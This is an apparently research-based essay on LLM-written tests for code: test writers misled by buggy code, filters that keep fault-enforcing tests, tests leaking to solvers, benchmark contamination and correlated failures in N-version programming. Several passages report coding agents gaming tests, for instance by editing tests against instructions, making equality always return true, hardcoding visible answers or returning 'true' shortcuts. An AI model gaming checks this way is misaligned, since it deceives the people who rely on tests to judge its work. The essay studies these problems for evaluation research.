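The most informative measure is *fault triggering*. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program and the reference solution return different outputs, regardless of which output the test expects. For `circular_shift`, the input 123 with a shift of 6 triggers the fault. A test with this input also detects the fault if it expects "321", but not if it expects "123". Tests written from the task alone had the highest detection rates, but often the lowest triggering rates. So the test writers that saw the program were generally no worse at finding inputs that trigger faults. They seem to have detected fewer faults because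 their tests expected the wrong outputs.

This is an inference, since Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected outputs directly. Huang and colleagues, who studied how incorrect code affects test generation, did check them for GPT-4 on HumanEval. From their figures, roughly 18% of GPT-4's tests had a wrong expected output when the prompt contained only the task, and roughly 23% did when it also included an incorrect program. Bad inputs were rare in both cases, so the code can still be useful for choosing inputs, as long as the expected outputs come from another source.

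### Correct code and a model's own code

Huang and colleagues showed models correct programs as well as incorrect ones, so their results show what a test writer can gain from seeing code. They tested 11 models from 2024 and earlier on 470 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, a collection of harder programming problems. For each task, every model saw the same correct program and the same incorrect one. The table gives the average accuracy of the tests, which is the share that the reference solution passed.

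| What the prompt contained | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 78.3% | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Task and correct program | 80.4% | 75.4% | 66.0% |
| Task and incorrect program | 57.1% | 46.3% | 37.9% |
| Correct program only | 64.1% | 67.5% | 55.3% |
| Incorrect program only | 57.2% | 46.1% | 37.6% |

When the prompt included an incorrect program, the task description made almost no difference to accuracy. This agrees with what Konstantinou and colleagues found using newer models and a different measure.

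The table also shows that adding a correct program to the task raised accuracy on HumanEval by 2.1 points, while adding an incorrect one lowered it by 21.2. Showing the code therefore raises accuracy on average only if more than about 91% of the programs are correct (21.2 divided by 21.2 + 2.1). An evaluator who already knew that so many were correct would have less need of the tests. On MBPP the break-even point is about 88%, and on APPS even correct programs slightly lowered accuracy. These figures are rough because the researchers left out tasks that every model had solved.

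The evidence from larger codebases is weaker. Huang and colleagues started with 993 real bugs and issues, but the models wrote usable tests for only 41. When the researchers credited only suites in which every test was correct, tests written from the buggy code detected 7.1% of the bugs in this subset, against 13.5% for tests written from the fixed code. The gap was smaller, at 31.0% against 35.3%, when they counted any correct test that caught the bug.

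Huang and colleagues found that incorrect code misled models less, on average, when the models had written it themselves. Switching from a correct program to an incorrect one lowered test accuracy by 8.5 points when the model had written both programs, compared with 17.1 points when the programs came from elsewhere.

The results behind this average varied widely between models. On HumanEval, Llama 3's test accuracy fell 76.2 points when it was shown other incorrect programs and 31.4 points when it was shown its own. GPT-4 had the opposite pattern, with tests that were 16.1 points less accurate with its own incorrect code and 6.6 points more accurate with incorrect code from elsewhere. There is no obvious reason for incorrect code to improve the tests, so some of these differences are probably noise.

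The design also excludes tasks that a model always gets wrong. The comparison uses the same tasks throughout, so a task counts only if the model has written both a correct and an incorrect program for it. If a model always reads `circular_shift` as an ordinary rotation, it never writes a correct version, and the task is excluded. Self-testing fails completely on such a task, because the model will expect "123" whether or not it sees its own program.

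Self-testing thus combines two risks. The model may misread the task the same way twice, and it may copy an error from code it can see. Huang and colleagues' result concerns only the copying. It is no reason to trust a model's tests of its own work, but it is evidence against a common remedy, pasting the program into a different model and asking for tests, because the new model may well be misled as much or more.

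### AgentCoder's separate test writer

Some of the same researchers made an early attempt at this separation in *AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It divides the work among a programmer agent, a test designer agent and a script that runs the tests. The test designer sees the task but not the program. If a test fails, the programmer agent gets the error message and revises its code.

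AgentCoder compared using separate agents to write the program and the tests with using a single agent that wrote the program and then the tests in one conversation. With GPT-3.5-turbo, separate agents raised the accuracy of the tests from 61.0% to 87.8% on HumanEval and from 51.8% to 89.9% on MBPP. The final programs' pass@1 on HumanEval also rose, from 71.3% to 79.9%.

The paper offers two explanations. The program may bias tests that follow it, or a single agent may do worse because it has to divide its attention between two jobs. The test designer's separate prompt may also explain some of the improvement. It was detailed and asked for basic cases, edge cases and large inputs, so the prompts and the roles changed together. Other results in the paper suggest that prompts matter a great deal. Among systems that used GPT-3.5-turbo to write code and tests together, test accuracy on HumanEval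 ranged from 47.0% to 67.1%. If accuracy can vary by 20 points without any separation, the 26.8-point improvement can't all be attributed to hiding the program. The experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues is better evidence on that question because it held the test-writing method fixed and changed only the input.

One of AgentCoder's own examples shows that a test writer can make the same mistake as the programmer without seeing the program. The task is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer to each other than a given threshold. The programmer agent's code wrongly returns true when the difference is *equal to* the threshold, and the test designer made the same mistake in two of its eight tests. One test expects true for the list `[1.0, 2.5, 3.5, 5.0]` with a threshold of 1.0, although the closest two numbers are exactly 1.0 apart. The other expects true for three identical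 numbers with a threshold of 0. The faulty program passes both tests, which a correct program would fail.

If a correct program fails a wrong test, a system like this sends it back for repair. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found that models struggle to debug their code with tests they wrote themselves, because biased tests give misleading feedback. Models did better when they examined the program's intermediate values as it ran, instead of relying only on whether the tests passed.

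### Tools that keep only passing tests

Some test generators go further and run each new test on the current program, then discard it if it fails. This suits regression tests, which guard working code against later changes. But if the program is faulty, fault-revealing tests fail by definition, so the tool discards them and keeps only weak and fault-enforcing tests.

Mathews and Nagappan tested two such tools, CoverAgent and CoverUp, on 287 faulty programs that students had written for an introductory Python course. Both tools used GPT-4o and tried to raise coverage. CoverAgent drops failing tests and tells the model to avoid similar ones. CoverUp shows the model the failure and asks it to fix the test, so the model may replace a correct expected output with the program's wrong one. They used GitHub Copilot as a comparison because it does not run its tests.

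| Result | Copilot | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 194 | 470 (discarded) | 400 (discarded) |
| Invalid | 66 | 1,296 (discarded) | 235 (discarded) |
| Weak | 15 | 116 | 29 |
| Fault-enforcing | 12 | 171 | 62 |

The discarded entries are tests that the tools rejected during generation. The other entries are finished test suites, with at most one per program. CoverUp produced no suite for 196 of the programs.

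Fault-enforcing suites made up 59.6% of CoverAgent's output and 68.1% of CoverUp's, but only 4.2% of Copilot's. Much of this gap arises because the filter removes every suite that fails on the faulty program. It is fairer to compare only the 27 Copilot suites that passed on the faulty program, of which 12 (44%) were fault-enforcing. The filter therefore does harm mainly by discarding the tests that reveal the bug. About two-thirds of Copilot's suites exposed the bug, while none of the suites that the other two tools delivered could.

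There is a reason to discard failing tests. Of the 1,766 that CoverAgent rejected, 73% also failed on the reference solution, so most of them were bad. Without a reference solution, the tool can't distinguish failures caused by the program from those caused by the test. A person with the specification often could, but the tool deletes the tests before anyone sees them.

Mathews and Nagappan found the same pattern in SymPy, a widely used Python library for mathematics. From 2016 to 2019, its Morse code function had the wrong code for the digit 1. When they ran the two tools on the faulty version, both tools discarded the tests that involved encoding a 1.

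*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* follows such tests over time. The researchers inserted small faults into 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects, and chose faults that the projects' own tests had missed. A model then wrote tests from the faulty code and had up to six rounds to make each one pass. Between 8% and 17% of the resulting tests were fault-enforcing, depending on the project, and only 2.4% to 4.8% were fault-revealing. The fault-revealing tests remained only because the researchers retained tests that failed, which an ordinary tool would have deleted.

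After several later changes to the code, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one. The inserted faults were artificial, so real bugs might behave differently. A developer who fixes a bug that one of these tests enforces will see the test fail, and will have to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong.

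## When the solver sees the tests

A test writer that sees the program may copy its mistakes, and information can also leak from the tests to the solver. Suppose a solver has overlooked the reversal rule in `circular_shift` and then reads a test that expects "321" for 123 shifted by 6. It may reread the specification and fix its program, or it may just add a line that returns "321" for that one input, which passes the test but leaves the program incorrect. If the test wrongly expects "123", a solver that had understood the rule may remove it from its program and pass the test with incorrect code.

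A solver can get information about the tests in four ways. The tests can be in its prompt or its working directory. The runner can report results between attempts, which reveals something about tests the solver can't read. The model may also have been trained on the tests.

### Tests in the prompt

*Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) measured the first route on the 148 hardest tasks in BigCodeBench. Five fairly small models wrote programs from the description alone, with all the tests, or with about half of them. In two further conditions, the prompt included the tests but added "You must NOT use them to write your code". The full test suite graded every program. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

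| Model | No tests | All tests | All tests, use forbidden | Half the tests | Half the tests, use forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 24.3 | 50.7 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 40.5 |
| Phi-4 | 23.6 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 42.6 | 39.9 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 17.6 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 29.7 | 31.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 15.5 | 37.2 | 37.8 | 29.1 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 39.5 | 37.8 |

Seeing all the tests more than doubled every model's score. Copying expected outputs can't explain the whole gain, because each model still achieved 60% to 64% of it when it saw only half the tests and its program had to pass the hidden half too.

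Much of the gain seems to come from learning what the tests require, because BigCodeBench's tests are often more precise than its descriptions. In one task, the program must get data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, all the models assumed a local file would be given as an ordinary path. The tests use file URLs, which begin with `file://`, and the models that saw the tests handled only that form. Their programs scored better but would fail on an ordinary path.

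Visible tests can also do harm when they are correct. Another task requires an exception if certain data is missing. OpenCoder handled this correctly when given half the tests. When given all of them, it defaulted to an empty dictionary like the one in a test, so the exception never occurred and the program failed.

### Why an instruction is not a barrier

Forbidding the models to use the tests changed pass@1 by at most 3.2 points, and sometimes raised it, but it did change the code. With half the tests visible, Phi-4's programs differed from those it wrote without tests by an average of 39 lines. Adding the instruction reduced the difference to 16 lines, but the programs passed almost as often as they did without it. A reviewer who only compared the programs could easily have concluded that the instruction worked.

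An instruction to ignore the tests leaves them in the prompt, so the model still generates each token of its program from the whole prompt, including the expected outputs. Even a model that tried to obey would have trouble. For example, once it has read in the tests that local files arrive as `file://` URLs, it can't read the description as if it didn't know that.

Instructions can do more against open rule-breaking. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in LiveCodeBench and in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, so that a program could pass only by violating its task description. GPT-5 passed 92% of one set of altered LiveCodeBench tasks under a loose prompt, but 1% under a strict prompt with instructions to stop and report any flawed tests. o3, an earlier OpenAI model, still passed 33% under the strict prompt.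 On SWE-bench, strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

### When the visible tests are wrong

Like those altered tests, a generated test with a wrong expected output contradicts the specification, though unintentionally. The solver has to choose which to follow.

In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) first measured how strongly tests influence a model when the description leaves a choice open. For example, a request to remove duplicates from a list doesn't specify the order of the result. For the input `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, one prompt showed the expected output as `[3, 1, 2]`, which keeps the original order, and another showed it as `[1, 2, 3]`, which is sorted. Each prompt had three such examples. The model wrote one program per prompt, and the researchers ran both programs on 30 new inputs. They counted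 a success only if each program followed the rule behind its own examples on all 30.

Across 120 such pairs, success ranged from 11.1% to 65.8%. When the prompt stated both rules in words, the two strongest models implemented them every time, so they failed because they did not infer the rule from examples. Tests are therefore an unreliable way to communicate a rule, even to a model that can implement it.

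In a second experiment, the prompt gave a full task description and up to three examples, with either correct or deliberately wrong outputs. The table shows success in the first experiment, then accuracy on MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP. The researchers measured accuracy on inputs that were not in the prompt.

| Model | Followed both rules | Description only | Correct examples | Wrong examples |
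|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.1% | 66.3% | 73.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 11.1% | 60.4% | 69.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.2% | 66.2% | 76.1% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 60.6% | 72.2% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.8% | 70.9% | 79.5% | 47.4% |

With wrong examples, the two strongest models scored more than 23 points lower than with the description alone, and about 31 or 32 points lower than with correct examples. The three weaker models lost little or nothing relative to the description alone. The models best at learning from tests were also the most easily misled by them, although five models are too few to establish a general rule. All five either had no reasoning mode or ran with it off, so a model that reasons before it answers might detect more of the contradictions.

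The experiment probably differs from ordinary use in two ways, with opposite effects. Nearly all the examples in a prompt were wrong, whereas a generated suite usually contains many correct tests. But the researchers simply changed the outputs, so the errors did not have to follow any sensible rule. When a test writer misreads the task, its errors all fit one plausible reading, which may well make them more persuasive.

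Showing the solver the tests can greatly raise its score while making its code less correct. Suppose a solver working alone reads 95% of tasks correctly and a test writer reads 80% correctly, with independent errors and one tempting misreading per task. The two agree on 0.76 + 0.01 = 77% of tasks, so 77% of programs pass. If the solver sees the tests and always adopts the test writer's reading, every program passes, but only 80% are correct. The pass rate is 23 points higher than when the solver worked alone, even though the share of correct programs is 15 points lower. Using two unrelated models would not prevent this, because the solver picks up the test writer's mistakes from the tests.

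### Tests in the working directory

A coding agent can read any file the evaluation leaves accessible, and may be able to edit it. In the altered SWE-bench tasks, some agents edited the tests although the prompt told them not to. Others left the tests unchanged but made Python's equality check always return true, or had a function count its calls so that it could return different outputs for the same input. Making the test files read-only stopped the edits but not the other tricks. Hiding the tests reduced the rate of successful violations to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks.

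Evaluators sometimes leave tests behind by accident. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests for the same codebase. In the first run, the evaluators graded each request inside the agent's own container and left the tests there, so the agent could read them while it worked on later requests. The agent never saw the tests for the new behaviour, but GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 still scored 4 to 5 points higher than in a second run, where the evaluators graded a throwaway copy of the container. The old tests helped the agents avoid breaking existing features and showed them the names and conventions that later tests would assume.

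The size of a gap between visible and hidden test scores is harder to interpret. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents. Eleven of those runs scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones, and in one of them the coding agent had written the answers to its two visible cases into the code. Some of the gap reflects fragile software rather than overfitting. Of the hidden-case executions that the researchers traced, 58% failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the new agent crashed or ran out of time.

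*OWE-Bench* (2026) warns that agents may also score lower on hidden cases because those cases are harder. To control for this on a task about designing concrete buildings, the researchers compared the agents' gap in reward between visible and hidden cases with the gap for the best-known designs, which were fixed in advance. The agents' gap was larger by 0.107, but about half of the excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set.

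### Feedback between attempts

Even if the solver can't open the tests, it learns about them whenever the runner reports a result. Information theory puts an upper limit on how much it can learn. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit, so a report of which of 20 tests failed carries at most 20 bits, and five rounds of reports carry at most 100.

| Feedback after each attempt | Maximum per round | Maximum over five rounds |
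|---|---|---|
| Single pass or fail | 1 bit | 5 bits |
| Number of failed tests | 4.4 bits | 22 bits |
| Which tests failed | 20 bits | 100 bits |
| Full logs | limited only by their length | limited only by their length |

The real amount of information is usually lower because test results tend to be correlated. If a program crashes, all 20 tests fail, and listing each failure adds nothing. A loop that reports only pass or fail, runs for up to five rounds and stops at the first pass can end in only six ways, so it reveals at most about 2.6 bits.

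But a detailed report can give away a lot at once. Suppose all 20 tests call a function that returns true or false, and the solver knows the inputs. One list of failed tests reveals every expected output, because the solver can just reverse its answers on those tests. If the report gave only a single pass or fail for the whole set, the solver would have to search more than a million combinations. The table also leaves out the test names. A name like `test_shift_larger_than_length` would show a solver which rule it had missed. A full log reveals even more, because a typical failure message prints the expected output next to the actual one.

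*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a leak of this kind. Two agents, Claude and Codex, repeatedly revised a program for processing Quran recitation data, and the failure report printed the expected answers. For a second study, the researchers removed the answers and held back part of the data. On the visible data, the best Codex run had an error of 0.0075 and the best Claude run had an error of 0.0441. On the held-back data, the same Codex run had an error of 0.0869, higher than the Claude run's 0.0796. Removing the answers from the report had not stopped the agents from fitting the visible data.

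*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) found that less detailed feedback doesn't guarantee better code. The study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o to fix 449 real bugs, with tests that the same model had generated from the bug report. If a fix failed its generated test, the model revised the fix, or occasionally the test, for up to 15 rounds. Some fixes passed only after revision. The table shows how many of these failed the project's own tests.

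| What the model saw | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The test and extra debugging information | 14 of 22 (64%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Extra debugging information only | 13 of 18 (72%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Pass or fail only | 8 of 14 (57%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

By comparison, among fixes that passed the generated test without revision, 22% of Claude's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the project's tests. The comparison isn't quite fair because the revised fixes came from harder cases. The numbers in the table are also too small to rank the three kinds of feedback, but hiding the test clearly didn't solve the problem.

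One of the bugs, in the web framework Django, suggests why. Django's admin pages displayed JSON data with the wrong quotation marks. The generated test checked only the example in the bug report, `{"foo": "bar"}`. The revised fix passed that test but failed the project's own, which also included data that can't be converted to JSON. If a generated test is too narrow or wrong, a solver that tries to pass it is working towards the wrong goal, even if it can't read the test.

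Feedback from visible tests also stops once a program passes them, even if the program still has a security flaw that only a hidden test would catch. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) therefore distinguishes this feedback from tests shown in the prompt, which can influence every program.

### StrongDM's scenarios

The software company StrongDM has built its development process around hidden tests. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (February 2026), co-founder McCarthy describes a team in which agents write all the code and no human reviews it. Early on, the agents took shortcuts such as `return true`, which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. The team switched to what it calls scenarios, which describe how a user would work with the product from start to finish and are "often stored outside the codebase". A language model judges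 what share of the runs through these scenarios would probably satisfy the user.

In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, the programmer Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration, compares this to hiring an outside team to test the product aggressively. The comparison is reasonable, but neither account includes a controlled measurement. That would require having the same agents build the same software with visible and with hidden scenarios, then counting the faults in each version. Zhong and colleagues found a near-zero violation rate with hidden tests, which supports the general idea, though not StrongDM's system specifically.

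The code and the tests can still share errors in two ways. McCarthy writes that specifications and scenarios drive the agents until their work converges, so the agents presumably receive results from the scenarios, and each round reveals a little about the hidden ones. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises the second problem, that the model that writes the code and the model that judges it may have the same blind spots.

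### Tests in the training data

The fourth route is through training, before the evaluation starts. Public benchmarks take their tasks from public code, which developers also use to train models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. It also found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, because training had given them details that the tests required and the descriptions left out.

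Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure this on the same benchmark. They gave each model a task's identifier and small pieces of the bug report, and human experts checked whether it produced details that were not in the prompt. Every model recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18% of the tasks. The researchers then disguised the projects by renaming and rearranging the code without changing what it did (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), and scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same disguise did not lower scores on tasks created after the models' release, which suggests that it removes familiarity and doesn't just make the code harder to read.

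Newer models show more specific traces of the tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. An automatic judge found such unstated rules in the model's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

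The same paper also examined base models, which developers release before further training. After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four with their reference solutions, including a typo in the original. It recited 96% of the benchmark, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When the researchers counted every recited item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models. This correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of those items anyway.

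*SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer benchmark, provides some evidence on the other side. It compared successful submissions with the reference solutions and found little overlap in the text, so the models were not copying whole solutions. But a model can write its own code and still use one requirement memorized from a hidden test, which a text comparison would miss.

A leak during the run depends on how the evaluators set up the environment, and they can close it by moving a file or shortening a report. A leak in training is in the model's weights, so isolating the container doesn't remove it, a log audit won't show it because no file is opened, and any later model built on the same weights inherits it. Writing new tests for an old task helps only partly. The solver can't have memorized the new tests, but the test writer and the solver may both have memorized the same published solution, including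 its mistakes. New tasks protect better, at least until they are published and become training data.

### Test-driven development

Many programmers would object that a solver should see the tests. In test-driven development, programmers write tests before writing the code to pass them, so the tests serve as a precise specification. *Tests as Prompt* (Cui, 2025) applies this principle in a benchmark of 1,000 small web applications. Each prompt consists almost entirely of two tests, which are also used to grade the result. For a page that lets readers comment on a blog post, for example, the tests specify the button's label and the exact message that should appear afterwards.

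Hidden tests would be unfair if they checked such details, which no solver could guess. When Cui loosened the tests to accept the wording and library versions that weaker models had used, Llama 3.1 70B's pass rate rose from 10% to 79%. Most of its programs had apparently worked but did not match the tests exactly. An evaluator who hides the tests therefore needs to specify every name and message they check, or the tests will reject many working programs.

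Visible tests can also improve the code itself. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, correct examples raised accuracy on MBPP+ by 7 to 10 points over the description alone, and the grading used other inputs, so the programs were better. Accuracy did not clearly improve on the harder problems of LiveCodeBench. When Ahmed and colleagues let Claude revise its fixes against the project's real tests, the number of solved bugs rose modestly, from 229 to 243. Of the 223 fixes that passed those tests, 13 broke something else.

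Tests used to improve a program can't also serve as independent evidence that it is correct. If an agent keeps revising until the visible tests pass, wrong programs end up passing almost as often as correct ones. In the pass-rate formula, s and m both approach 1, so the score approaches 100% whatever the true accuracy is. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover that accuracy because it divides by s − m, which approaches 0.

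One compromise is to show the solver some tests and hold back others, which may do little harm to the solver's performance. Liang and colleagues compared sets of three tests that caught 92% of a collection of faulty programs with sets of three that caught only 62%. The two kinds worked about equally well as examples in a prompt, with differences between −0.6 and +1.1 points, although the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit of a few points from the stronger sets. An evaluator can therefore give the solver simple tests that clarify the task and save the most demanding ones for grading.

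## Common failures in programs written separately

Even if the solver and the test writer never see each other's work and neither has memorized the answers, they can still make the same mistakes, because they work from the same specification and a passage that misleads one may well mislead the other. Engineers met this problem decades before language models, when they tried to make software more reliable by writing it several times.

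In *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, separate teams write versions of the same program without talking to each other. The finished system runs every version on each input and returns the majority answer. If each of three programs fails on 1% of inputs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about 0.03% of inputs, so the system fails less than a thirtieth as often as one program. If all three fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't reduce the failure rate.

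### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives radar points, checks 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

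The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 true-or-false results was wrong. Even by this strict standard, six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs.

With failures this rare, independent programs should seldom fail together. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) estimates the expected number of joint failures at about 127. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about 100 standard deviations above that estimate. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

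Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on 936. If their failures were independent, the two programs would fail on the same input 0.3 times on average. In fact, program 20 failed on all 323 of the inputs that program 8 failed on.

About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in more than one program. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. The rest of the code in each program determined how often the mistake caused a failure.

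Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stressed that it tested only one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. Their original paper had said that N-version programming might still be useful, but less reliable than the theory predicted.

### Eckhardt and Lee's explanation

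Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs can fail together without any contact between their authors. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. An input with a high θ is hard. If someone picks two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

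$$P(\text{both fail}) = \text{mean}(\theta^2) = (\text{mean } \theta)^2 + \text{variance of } \theta$$

If failures were independent, the probability that two programs both fail on an input would be the square of the mean failure probability. Differences in difficulty between inputs add the variance of the failure probability to that figure. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

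Suppose θ is 0.55 on 10% of inputs and 0.05 on the other 90%. A typical program fails on 0.055 + 0.045 = 10% of inputs, so independence predicts that two programs both fail on 1%. The true figure is

$$0.1 \times 0.55^2 + 0.9 \times 0.05^2 = 3.25\%$$

The difference is the variance of θ, 0.0225. If one program fails on an input, the chance that the other also fails there rises from 10% to 32.5%. The first failure is a sign that the input is hard, not a cause of the second.

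The table shows what this does to a majority vote, counting the vote as a failure whenever most of the programs fail.

| Programs voting | Failure rate if failures are independent | Failure rate with the two levels of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 10% |

Majority voting works best with five programs, and adding more makes the system less reliable. Most programmers get the hard inputs wrong, so a larger vote is more likely to return a wrong result on those inputs. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting helps on average if there is no input that more than half of programmers get wrong.

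They had no data on how θ varies in practice, so they invented distributions. With one of these, it took seventeen programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion when difficulty varied, compared with five under independence. The formula also describes an average over all possible pairs of programs, so two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs.

### The same experiment with coding agents

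In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Each combination of system and model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers ran those programs on a million random inputs.

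Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, when only 115.36 would be expected if they failed independently. Most of that expected number comes from one poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and so had many chances to fail alongside another. Among the Pascal programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with an expected 2.7.

The programs also tended to fail on the same inputs. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those pairs, the two programs came from different agent systems. These counts fit only one grouping, in which 16 programs share one set of failures and two others share a different set. No agent had seen another's code, but the models had probably been trained on much of the same data.

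Voting still reduced failures. The researchers simulated all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups. The share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%. The fall in the mean is less impressive than it looks, because the one poor program raised the single-program mean from about 173 to 387.44.

A majority vote among three programs eliminates a mistake that only one of them makes, so the worst group of three failed on 419 inputs, while the worst single program failed on 10,469. The experiment covers one task, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so another run would give somewhat different numbers.

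### Hard requirements and ambiguous ones

Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to two of the 15 conditions, both of which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains the points. Many of the programs instead calculated the circle that passes *through* all three, which can be far larger. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. If the given radius is 2, the points fit, but a program with this fault would report that they don't.

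Two other conditions failed for a different reason. The specification does not settle whether to measure an angle on its inner or outer side. The choice would not matter with exact arithmetic, but the programs had to use a comparison function with limited precision, which makes the two methods give different answers in borderline cases. The reference program used one method, and the failing programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro used the other. It is debatable whether those programs were wrong, since they would have passed if the reference program had used their method.

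Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems too broad, because the requirement about circles is clear and the agents got the geometry wrong. A clearer sentence would resolve the question about angles, but it might not help a writer who believes that the two circles are the same. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults in their experiment came from ambiguities in the specification, which they had already corrected with the help of an earlier project. Shape of Code notes that people often blame the shared specification for common mistakes, but reports no known published study that tests this.

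Ambiguity is probably a bigger problem in everyday tasks, because nobody has tested and corrected their descriptions. A vague description, like the weakened ones that Konstantinou and colleagues used, forces both writers to guess. Taherkhani and colleagues had two graduate students classify 100 invalid generated tests. The most common problem, at 28%, was that the test expected behaviour that was not in the specification. A solver passes such a test if it makes the same guess as the test writer and fails if it makes a different but equally reasonable one.

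If the description of `circular_shift` did not mention large shifts, two writers who chose at random between rotating and reversing would agree half the time. Two language models would probably agree far more often, because both would default to ordinary rotation. Their agreement would be weak evidence of what the person who wrote the task wanted.

### Measuring overlap across many problems

Both experiments used the same anti-missile program. Nogueira and colleagues studied a much wider range of programs in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using twelve models, 224 programming-contest problems, five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the remaining solutions in pairs.

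Suppose two programs take the same T tests, and fail F₁ and F₂ of them. If the failures fall at random, the expected number of shared failures is E = F₁F₂/T. The researchers compare this with the observed number, O:

$$Z = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad V = \frac{F_1F_2(T-F_1)(T-F_2)}{T^2(T-1)}$$

If two programs each fail 10 of 100 tests, they should share one failure on average. The variance V is about 0.82, so the standard deviation is about 0.90. If they share six failures, Z is (6 − 1)/0.90, which puts the overlap about 5.5 standard deviations above the expected value. Because the formula uses each program's own number of failures, two bad programs don't get a high Z just because they fail many tests.

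The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures are more closely aligned on edge cases, but some of the increase comes from the larger number of edge-case tests. With T tests, the maximum Z is √(T − 1), which occurs when two programs fail exactly the same tests. This maximum is 3 for the ten ordinary tests per problem and about 4.4 for the edge cases, which averaged 20.6 per problem. As fractions of these maximums, the two results are much closer, at roughly 0.68 and 0.77.

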